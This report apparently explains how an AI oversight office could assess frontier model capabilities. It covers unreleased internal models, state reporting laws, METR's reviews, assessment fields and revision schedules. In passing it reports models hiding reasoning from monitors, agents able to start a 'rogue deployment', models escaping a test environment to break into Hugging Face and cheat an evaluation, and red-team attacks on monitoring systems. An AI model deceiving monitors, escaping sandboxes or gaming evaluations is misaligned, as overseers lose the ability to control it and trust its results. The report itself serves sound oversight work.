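5. Which ability that none of the office's current tests covers is most likely to appear in a released model within 12 months and to change a reviewer's decision? Give a probability and describe an observation that would prove you right. The office does not score this item, but if several panelists name the same ability, it writes a scored question about that ability for the next quarter and considers building a test.

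## Information that only developers hold

Developers often finish a model and use it internally months before anyone else can. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave dates for one case in a reply to a critic, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. It had announced Mythos in April. A regulator that relied on public sources therefore had little information about the models for about two months, then depended for two more on tests run by the few people with access.

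### How late a public assessment runs

Suppose an office tests only released models, needs two weeks to do so, and publishes an assessment every quarter. If developers release a model four months after they start using it, then by the time the next assessment is due, the current one describes what developers had seven and a half months earlier. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 4.3 months, so the best internal model could by then manage tasks more than three times as long as those the assessment describes. The four-month wait for Mythos was probably long, because Anthropic was deliberately holding it back. With a one-month wait, the tasks could still be about twice as long.

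The gap varies a good deal. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its most capable model on 15 July was an internal one called Model 2, which it judged only slightly better overall than Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, and had not released Models 2, 3 or 4 when METR reported on them in November.

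Leaving out unreleased models can also change the apparent shape of a trend. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate, and METR's figure, which included unreleased models, was 1.9.

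On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays two examples: a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Claude model, and an internal OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Axios's sources also described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

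A regulator can't record "far more capable" as a measurement in an assessment, because the sources are anonymous, many of them are worried, and the accounts of the story give no test scores. The mathematical proofs are firmer evidence, because other people can check them without trusting whoever supplied them, but they reveal little about capabilities in hacking or biology.

Developer staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a developer did that, an oversight office that assessed only public models would see progress level off while the internal models kept improving.

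### Early access to models

Under the voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States, the developer decides which model to share before release, when to share it, and how much supporting information to provide. In an early example, the two governments' testing bodies, then called US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the technical report is dated 19 November. The two bodies had their results in time for the release, but a reviewer in a third country had to wait another four weeks for the details.

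Access tied to a release also comes too late for some risks. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can do damage before deployment, because the developer's staff are already using it and somebody might steal it. In early 2026, METR tried another arrangement, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had during a set period, including the models' raw reasoning, whether or not a release was coming. The companies also answered questions about how staff used and monitored AI.

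METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could make such a deployment hard to shut down, but it expected that to change within months.

An office that wants to compare developers needs to know the terms of the pilot as well as its finding. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A fifth company might have joined, disliked what METR found and left without readers knowing, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole. Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes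 dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

### Reports that the law requires

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. A duty to report planned training would have given regulators earlier warning than anything the states now require.

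California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for developers' staff, that it covers companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with about 10^26 FLOP or more. The law therefore applies even if a developer never releases a model. A stricter tier applies to covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

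These large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developers set and tell the office about. METR (2026) puts the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as autonomous cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

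This is the closest thing in American law to a regular account of models that nobody outside the developer has seen, but the developer writes the summary, which concerns risk and need not include any test scores. If better safeguards offset a large gain in capability, a company could honestly report that its risk is unchanged without revealing the gain. The summary goes to an emergency agency that doesn't test models, and the law gives foreign offices no right to see it.

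Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same agency within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
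- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California requires developers to report an event that harmed nobody only if it involved deception. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an account of the Axios story, describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Whether California's duty covered this episode seems to depend on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much they raised the risk of something far worse. A sudden gain in ability, however large, does not count as an incident.

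Officials keep both the summaries and the incident reports out of public records. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. No such report was due before then, so the public can't yet tell what incidents were reported in the law's first year.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

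Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic had written a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. In reply, Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That may well be true, but the arrangement leaves regulators with little to enforce in the months before a model's release.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature would then have to act on the advice. Because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, a definition left unchanged for years could miss some very capable models.

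New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) says that amendments bring the act closer to the Californian law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. The reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which must publish a report each year. A 72-hour deadline is much more useful than California's 15 days to an office deciding whether to retest a model, but developers can delay the determination that starts the 72 hours.

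Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 and also in force from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists confidential channels for employees alongside duties to publish safety practices and report significant incidents. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits may prove the most valuable addition for an oversight office, because a quarterly summary is more useful if someone outside the company has checked it against the underlying records. Their value will depend on how much of the internal work the auditors can see.

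### Employees who report

Employees can disclose information that a company would leave out of a summary. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From 2027, the attorney general will report anonymised totals each year.

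California's protection covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. It might not cover an engineer on a training team who notices that a new model has become startlingly good at finding software flaws. An impressive result is also not, by itself, a danger or a violation.

Many of those who have spoken up have gone to the public instead. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay arguing that the leading companies were not nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes Robinson calling such resignations "something of a cliché". Axios's two dozen sources talked to reporters, and after the story appeared, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

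Employَees' reports arrive irregularly and come from people who are alarmed, so an office shouldn't treat the number of reports as a measure of anything. A quarter with few reports could mean that all is well or that staff are afraid of losing their shares. The reports are most useful as a reason to ask a precise question. If an employee says that an internal model has solved a task on which released models fail, the office can ask the developer for that specific result, which is harder to evade than a general request for news.

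### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can also work inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and records, as METR has done several times. According to METR's index of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises test safeguards more than capabilities, but a submission usually relies on both.

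METR's conclusions about Anthropic's risk reports changed with the kind of access it had. Anthropic voluntarily publishes a risk report every three to six months. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used models. METR thought this was weak evidence of the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

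On 20 October, METR published its review of the August report's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

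Anyone who maintains a capability assessment should worry if it rates risk as low because ability is limited, since that conclusion no longer holds when ability grows. Anthropic had finished training at least one more model by the time METR published.

METR had far more information for its assessment of the pace of AI research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, the efficiency of training methods, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. In a small number of cases, Anthropic declined to share information that it considered too sensitive.

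METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a figure of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considered this number very uncertain too. If the pace has doubled and 80 percent of the increase is due to AI, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. In informal polls, staff rated themselves about 12 times as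 productive with the newest internal model. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast.

The result could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up progress again. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

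Outsiders can't check most of this information. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

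The conclusion still seems useful. METR takes no payment for such work, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that developers have given it free access and computing credits. METR had been sceptical of Anthropic's evidence in May, and its staff had not expected a large acceleration, so its change of position after seeing the data is more convincing than a finding everyone expected. An office could reasonably put "about twice as fast, on one evaluator's judgement" in its assessment, as long as it doesn't apply the figure to other developers, whose data METR did not examine.

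### Secrecy and the need to know

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR had described. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

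This is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a public office whose staff are bound to secrecy, provided the office can protect what it holds, which is not trivial. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an office holding the secrets of five developers would attract more determined attackers.

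The office can reduce the risk to developers' secrets by collecting less information. To describe what internal models can do, it needs the date training finished, the number of people and agents using the model, and scores on the office's own private tests, run with its usual scaffold and token limit. None of this reveals how the developer trained the model. Predicting next year's models requires some secret information, such as trends in compute and training efficiency. Staff could read that on the developer's premises and take away only their written conclusions.

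Somebody independent should also judge the redactions. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether each removal was appropriate. An office could make this a standard condition, and ask for a range wherever a developer wants to remove a number. A range such as "between 1.5 and 3 times" is far more useful to a reviewer than a redaction, and reveals very little to a competitor.

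Voluntary arrangements are limited because the company can stop cooperating when the news is bad. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants lawmakers to read METR's full report. The EU AI Office can already demand information, and some bills now before Congress would place government evaluators inside companies. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators, and McCandlish presented METR's review as an example of why that is a good idea.

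Until an office has such powers, it can at least show which developers have not provided information. Before the work begins, it could announce which developers have agreed to take part, so that none can withdraw unnoticed. For each developer, its assessment could then give the dates of the newest internal model the office has information on and the newest public model. If the first date is missing or the two are the same, readers will know that the entry describes only what the developer has chosen to release.

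## Writing the assessment and deciding when to revise it

An office collects very different kinds of evidence by scanning public sources, running tests, surveying experts and questioning developers. On hacking alone, it might have a dozen successful runs against one simulated network, a panel's median forecast, a developer's redacted summary and an anonymous quotation in the press. The office sorts this material into entries, each covering one ability and making a claim definite enough that a reviewer can compare a submission with it.

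### The fields of an entry

The example below uses evidence from early December 2026. Its level comes from a five-level scale that an office could write for this ability. At level 1, a model solves isolated exercises. At level 2, it sometimes takes over a weakly defended network, and at level 3 it nearly always does. At level 4, it takes over a hardened network that nobody is watching, and at level 5 it does so while defenders respond.

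| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | Taking control of a company's Windows network without human help, starting with a network connection but no login details |
| Best evidence | AISI's Zero Energy test, published 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, with safeguards off |
| Level | 4 of 5 |
| Confidence | High for this network, low for others |
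| Dissent | Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets |
| Expected change | Downloadable models about as capable will probably arrive during 2027, according to Peter Haigh of the NCSC |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027 |

A colleague could reasonably argue for level 3 because AISI had turned off some of the network's protections. That argument belongs in the dissent field, along with the observation that would settle it, such as the result of a test on a fully protected network.

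The office should set the level from its strongest evidence rather than an average of all its evidence, because an anonymous quotation doesn't make twelve successful runs less convincing. When two good sources disagree, the entry should give both figures and indicate which is firmer. For example, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four or five months on 70 separate hacking tasks, but by around seven months on simulated networks. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it came from fewer scenarios.

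The expiry date lets reviewers tell an old entry from a new one. After that date, a reviewer must ask the office to check the entry before citing it as current.

### Levels or prose

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies, has published ratings that resemble the level field. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts wrote five-level scales for nine human abilities. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The experts used formal tests where these existed and otherwise relied on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024, at the end of a five-year process.

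OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* placed AI at level 3 on four scales: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It placed AI at level 2 on the other five, which include problem solving and social interaction. A minister can understand these results in a minute. Because human abilities change so little, the scales should also last longer than most benchmarks, which Sarma and colleagues say often reach their ceiling within two years.

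A reviewer would have to check what each rating is based on, though. Each one describes the best AI system of any kind, so it can mislead somebody who is judging a language model. The rating for creativity, for example, rests on AlphaZero, a system that plays board games, while the OECD considers language models typical of level 2. The two chapters also define a level differently. In one, a system must reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, and in the other, most of them. Language models met only the looser definition of level 3 in language, because they still invented facts and could not learn as they went along.

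None of the nine abilities corresponds to hacking or dangerous biology. The OECD built the scales mainly for education and employment policy, and OECD (2026) has since mapped them to occupations. An oversight office could borrow the method, but it would need its own scales.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents its findings in continuous prose and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. Specialists commented on early drafts. A group of senior researchers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a combined draft, but the writers kept control of the text.

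Prose can describe unevenness that a single level hides, such as systems that answer expert science questions but miscount the objects in a picture, but it is harder to compare new models against. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), a press release, describes tasks that would take a person multiple hours. Both statements may be correct, because only the first requires reliability. However, a reviewer who read only one could misjudge a new model by a factor of four or more in task length.

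Dissent is also harder to see in a synthesis. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on some points, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views. An office should probably give each entry a level, a paragraph of explanation and a named objection where there is one.

### Saying how sure the office is

People disagree widely about what words like "likely" mean, so British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale called the probability yardstick. On it, "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent, "likely" means 55 to 75 percent and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent. Haigh said it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks. That wording has no clear place on the scale. It is fine in a public warning, but in an entry one reviewer might take it to mean 40 percent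 and another 70.

Likelihood and confidence also need separate wording. Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, and confidence describes how good the evidence for that probability is. An office might consider it likely that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a second hardened network, but have low confidence in that judgement because every run so far attacked the same network. If it merged the two into "moderately likely", a reviewer couldn't tell whether more testing would help.

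It is also worth recording whether the true level could be higher or lower than the estimate. AISI regards its Astra results as a floor, so the entry could give the level as "at least 4".

AISI also states the limits of some of its results. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI warned in May that its trend data did not show how the rate of progress would change, when AI would reach particular thresholds or how models would perform against defended company systems. In the Trends Report, AISI asked readers not to treat the findings as a forecast, though many will extrapolate from a published doubling time anyway.

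### From capability to risk

The office needs a threat model to work out what risk an ability poses. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how somebody could use the ability to cause harm and what might stop them. A simple one for network attacks has three steps: a criminal group gets into a company's network, takes control of it, and finishes before anyone responds. If the group's chances of success at these steps are 50, 20 and 30 percent, assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the whole attack works 3 percent of the time. An AI model that raises the chance at the second step to 90 percent and changes nothing else raises the total to 13.5 percent. If defenders then respond faster and cut the chance at the last step to just under 7 percent, the total falls back to 3 percent, although the AI model is as capable as before.

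Zero Energy provides evidence about only the middle step, because it had a setup error and no defenders. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which matters most for this threat model. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the other steps could be easy against a company with weak defences.

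Assessors will not be able to assign a probability to some threat models. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and risks with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. An AI office that contributes to such a register should keep its own entry for any risk the register drops, because the underlying AI capability may still be growing.

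### Public and classified versions

AISI doesn't publish the details of its high-risk test tasks, since they could help somebody misuse a model. An office can keep such details private by writing two versions of each entry. The public version gives the level, confidence, evidence date and expiry date. The restricted version adds the tasks, records of the runs and anything developers supplied in confidence.

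The public and secret versions of the assessment should give the same level. If secret evidence raises the level, the office can publish the higher one without explaining why. Keeping the lower level in the public version would mislead foreign offices and companies that rely on it to plan their defences.

Similarly, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months by February 2026 but did not publish the estimate until May. Until then, its public figure was still eight months. Anyone who used that figure would have expected the measure to grow about threefold in a year, while the new estimate implied nearly sixfold growth. AISI may have wanted time to check the result, but it could have attached a warning to the old figure while it did so.

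### How long an assessment stays accurate

Even a perfect assessment describes the past, because the office needs time to write it and then leaves it in force until the next edition. Let T be the interval between editions, L the production lag from the evidence cut-off to publication, and d the doubling time of the measure, all in months. Just before the office replaces an edition, its evidence is T + L months old, and the measure has doubled (T + L)/d times since. The old edition therefore understates the measure by a factor of

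2^((T + L)/d)

If d is 4 months, an annual assessment with a three-month lag is too low by a factor of 2^(15/4), or about 13, by the time the next one is published. A quarterly assessment with a one-month lag is too low by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.2, on publication day and by a factor of 2 when the next one is published.

An office that wants to keep the error within a factor k can turn the formula around to find the longest interval it can allow:

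T = d × log₂(k) − L

The table gives the answer for a one-month lag and several measured doubling times. One of these doubling times comes from a study by the safety firm Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Doubling time | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
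| 4.2 months (METR, mainly software) | 1.5 months | 3.2 months | 7.4 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking, February 2026) | 1.7 months | 3.7 months | 8.4 months |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, hacking, since 2024) | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 10.4 months |
| 8 months (AISI, hacking, November 2025) | 3.7 months | 7 months | 15 months |

With METR's figure, an office that tolerates a factor of 2 has to publish about every three months. METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 104 to 158 days, so T ranges from 2.4 to 4.2 months. Each extra month of lag shortens T by a month. If the lag were longer than 4.2 months, the assessment would be too low by more than a factor of 2 on the day it came out, however often the office published.

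The office can choose k by looking at the next capability threshold. If the best model can handle four-hour tasks and extra scrutiny begins at 16 hours, a fourfold error would be enough to miss the crossing. Publishing every seven months would then be just often enough on METR's central estimate. At the fast end of METR's range, the longest acceptable interval is a little under six months.

A reader who knows the doubling time can correct an old figure, and the expected-change field should help with this. But the correction gets less reliable as the figure ages. METR's range implies growth by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 over four months, and by a factor of 7 to 21 over 15 months.

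The doubling time can go out of date, so an office also has to revise the interval between its updates. An office that relied on AISI's eight-month figure in November 2025 would have chosen a seven-month interval to stay within a factor of 2. Under AISI's February estimate, an assessment on that schedule could be off by a factor of 3.3, and newer models soon outpaced that estimate too.

### Where the formula fails

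The formula assumes steady exponential growth, which a percentage score can't sustain because a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks can't double its score. For a measure that rises in a straight line, the office should estimate the shortfall by multiplying the yearly gain by the age of the evidence in years. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so an assessment would be 17.5 points too low with 15-month-old evidence and less than 5 points too low with four-month-old evidence.

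Changes in test conditions can also look like growth. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens per task, the length of task the model could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's doubling time, that equals about ten months of progress, though the model had not changed. A measured d is therefore valid only for a fixed token budget.

For the longest tasks, the growth rate may be based on few measurements. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In practical laboratory work, there may be no trend to extrapolate, since the trial of 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI.

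Sudden jumps like the one on Zero Energy are a bigger problem for the schedule, because a doubling time can't describe a move from never to always. The office should ask how long such a jump could go unrecorded. If jumps are equally likely at any point in the cycle, the average wait for an edition that includes one is T/2 + L, which is nine months for the annual assessment with a three-month lag and two and a half months for the quarterly one with a one-month lag. If even two and a half months is too long, the office needs a way to revise the assessment between editions.

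### Real publication cycles

The International AI Safety Report began as an annual publication, with a first edition in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep up. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) reproduces the first interim update, which appeared on 15 October and covered capabilities. The department's *Second key update* (2025), dated 25 November, covers safeguards and risk management. A reader interested only in capabilities therefore waited almost nine months for the first update, then less than four for the next full edition on 3 February 2026.

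That edition used evidence published before December 2025, so its lag was about two months, which is quick for a document with so many reviewers. With METR's doubling time and a year between editions, its estimate would still be too low by a factor of about 10 by the time the next edition appeared. Early signs suggest the gap is growing faster than that. If "reliably" means METR's 80 percent standard, the edition estimated that the best agents could complete tasks of about half an hour. On 8 May, METR measured Mythos Preview at just over three hours, about six times as long, whereas the formula predicts growth by a factor of 2.3 since the start of December.

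The OECD was slower: it fixed its ratings in November 2024 and gives the release date as 3 June 2025, almost seven months later. It planned a first update for the start of 2026 and a monthly expert survey modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators current as one of the project's two priorities for 2026. A frequent survey complements a scale that changes slowly, because experts can report movement long before anyone agrees that AI has reached the next level.

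Britain's AI Security Institute mostly publishes findings as they become ready. Its Trends Report came out in December 2025 and covered models released up to October. In May 2026 it published the new doubling time and then, on 21 May, a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee. Its study of open-weight models followed in July. This gets individual results out quickly, but a reviewer has to assemble the current picture from separate posts and notice which ones have replaced parts of the Trends Report. METR keeps its time horizons on one regularly updated page, which is easier to use, but it warns that because of limited capacity it may measure some models late and skip others.

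Influenza vaccines offer the best example of a cycle that leads directly to a regulatory decision. Laboratories in more than 120 countries collect flu viruses throughout the year and send samples to a few specialist centres. The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes experts twice a year, in February for the next northern winter and in September for the next southern one, to review the results and recommend which strains vaccines should contain. National regulators then decide which strains to require, and manufacturers apply to change the strains in their licensed vaccines. Manufacturers generally don't have to repeat the large clinical trials, because the licence covers a method of making vaccine and the strains can change each year without regulators reassessing everything else.

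WHO sets its dates for choosing flu vaccine strains to allow about six months for manufacturing, so the choice can be wrong by the time people get the vaccine. WHO made its recommendation for the northern hemisphere in February 2014, and laboratories first detected an altered H3N2 virus in late March. That virus dominated the following winter, when the vaccine prevented only about 19 percent of flu illness needing medical care in the United States. WHO updated the strain for the southern vaccine in September, but that was too late for the northern one.

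An AI office doesn't have to allow time for vaccine manufacturing, so it can revise an entry the week it learns something new. It could also delay one entry without holding up the others, as WHO did in February 2019 when it announced most flu vaccine strains on time but took another month over H3N2 because recent viruses had become so varied. The office could, for example, publish its quarterly edition with the biology entry marked as pending.

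### Revision triggers

Google DeepMind uses something similar to a revision trigger for its own models. Its Frontier Safety Framework, a published policy on severe risks, defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause serious harm without extra protection. The company also sets lower alert thresholds. A model that passes one might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for a critical level in hacking but did not reach that level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

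An office can calculate an alert threshold from the formula for out-of-date assessments. If the critical level is 16 hours, tests take place every three months and the office needs another month to act, the measure can grow for four months before the office acts. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the alert threshold is 16/2^(4/4.2), or about 8.3 hours. At the fast end of METR's range, it is about seven hours. This threshold doesn't protect against a jump that passes both it and the critical level at once, which Zero Energy showed could happen.

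Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a two-layer early warning system for models that developers use internally, borrowing from the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In the first layer, developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report worrying abilities or security breaches to a central coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a standing group of specialists, who already have a plan for responding. Mehta also proposes reviewing the reporting form at least once a year and allowing emergency revisions when a new kind of risk appears.

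The second layer adjusts the safeguards that a developer must maintain, such as network isolation and independent audits. It relies on three measures: how much harm a model could do if it went wrong, how thoroughly experts have tested it, and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. Mehta estimates the first as

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the highest in the industry. If a developer connects an internal model to many more systems and R rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the figure quadruples. The coordinator would then recalculate it, even though the model had not changed.

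Mehta worries mainly that developers will game triggers. If heavy duties begin at a score of 50, a developer has a strong reason to stop at 49. Mehta would therefore base the ordinary requirements on trailing measures, taken over weeks to a few quarters. But trailing measures react slowly. If an index stands at 100 for two months and jumps to 160 in the third, its three-month average is only 120. Mehta would therefore also tighten controls immediately on a model that crosses a danger threshold announced in advance. This combination seems right for an assessment too, with trends deciding the regular editions and a few serious findings forcing an early one.

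The relative scales are a weakness. The most autonomous model always scores 1 for A, so if every developer's models became twice as autonomous, no value of A would change. Mehta partly offsets this by adding danger thresholds and benchmark trends to the industry-wide index that shows when progress is surging. The proposal also has no legal force. Mehta describes it as a voluntary pilot that could later become law, and acknowledges that neither American agency it would involve can currently require such reports.

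For the hacking entry, an office might choose these triggers:

- Any tested model takes over a hardened network from outside it, or while defenders are responding.
- A downloadable model completes Zero Energy in at least one run.
- A new tool or a larger budget at least doubles the task length that an existing model can handle.
- Investigators confirm a real attack in which a model took control of a company's network without human help.

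Each trigger needs a named official to check it and a deadline, perhaps 14 days, for reissuing the entry or explaining why it still stands. Sarma and colleagues suggest broader triggers for revising assumptions about the pace of AI, including a system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and the automation of more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test the first, but the second would depend on developers' internal data and on agreement about how to measure the share of research that is automated.

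The office can't write a trigger for an ability it hasn't thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The office therefore still needs scheduled editions, in which somebody asks whether the list of entries is complete.

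### Frequent revision against stable rules

If a trigger fires whenever a result lands above the top of a 95 percent range, chance alone will set it off about 2.5 percent of the time. An office that checks 20 models a year on ten abilities makes 200 checks and can expect five false alarms. Requiring a second test to confirm the result would cut that to about one every eight years, as long as the second test uses different tasks, because a flaw in shared tasks could cause both alarms. Confirmation might take another two weeks, so the office should tell reviewers straight away that it is checking the entry.

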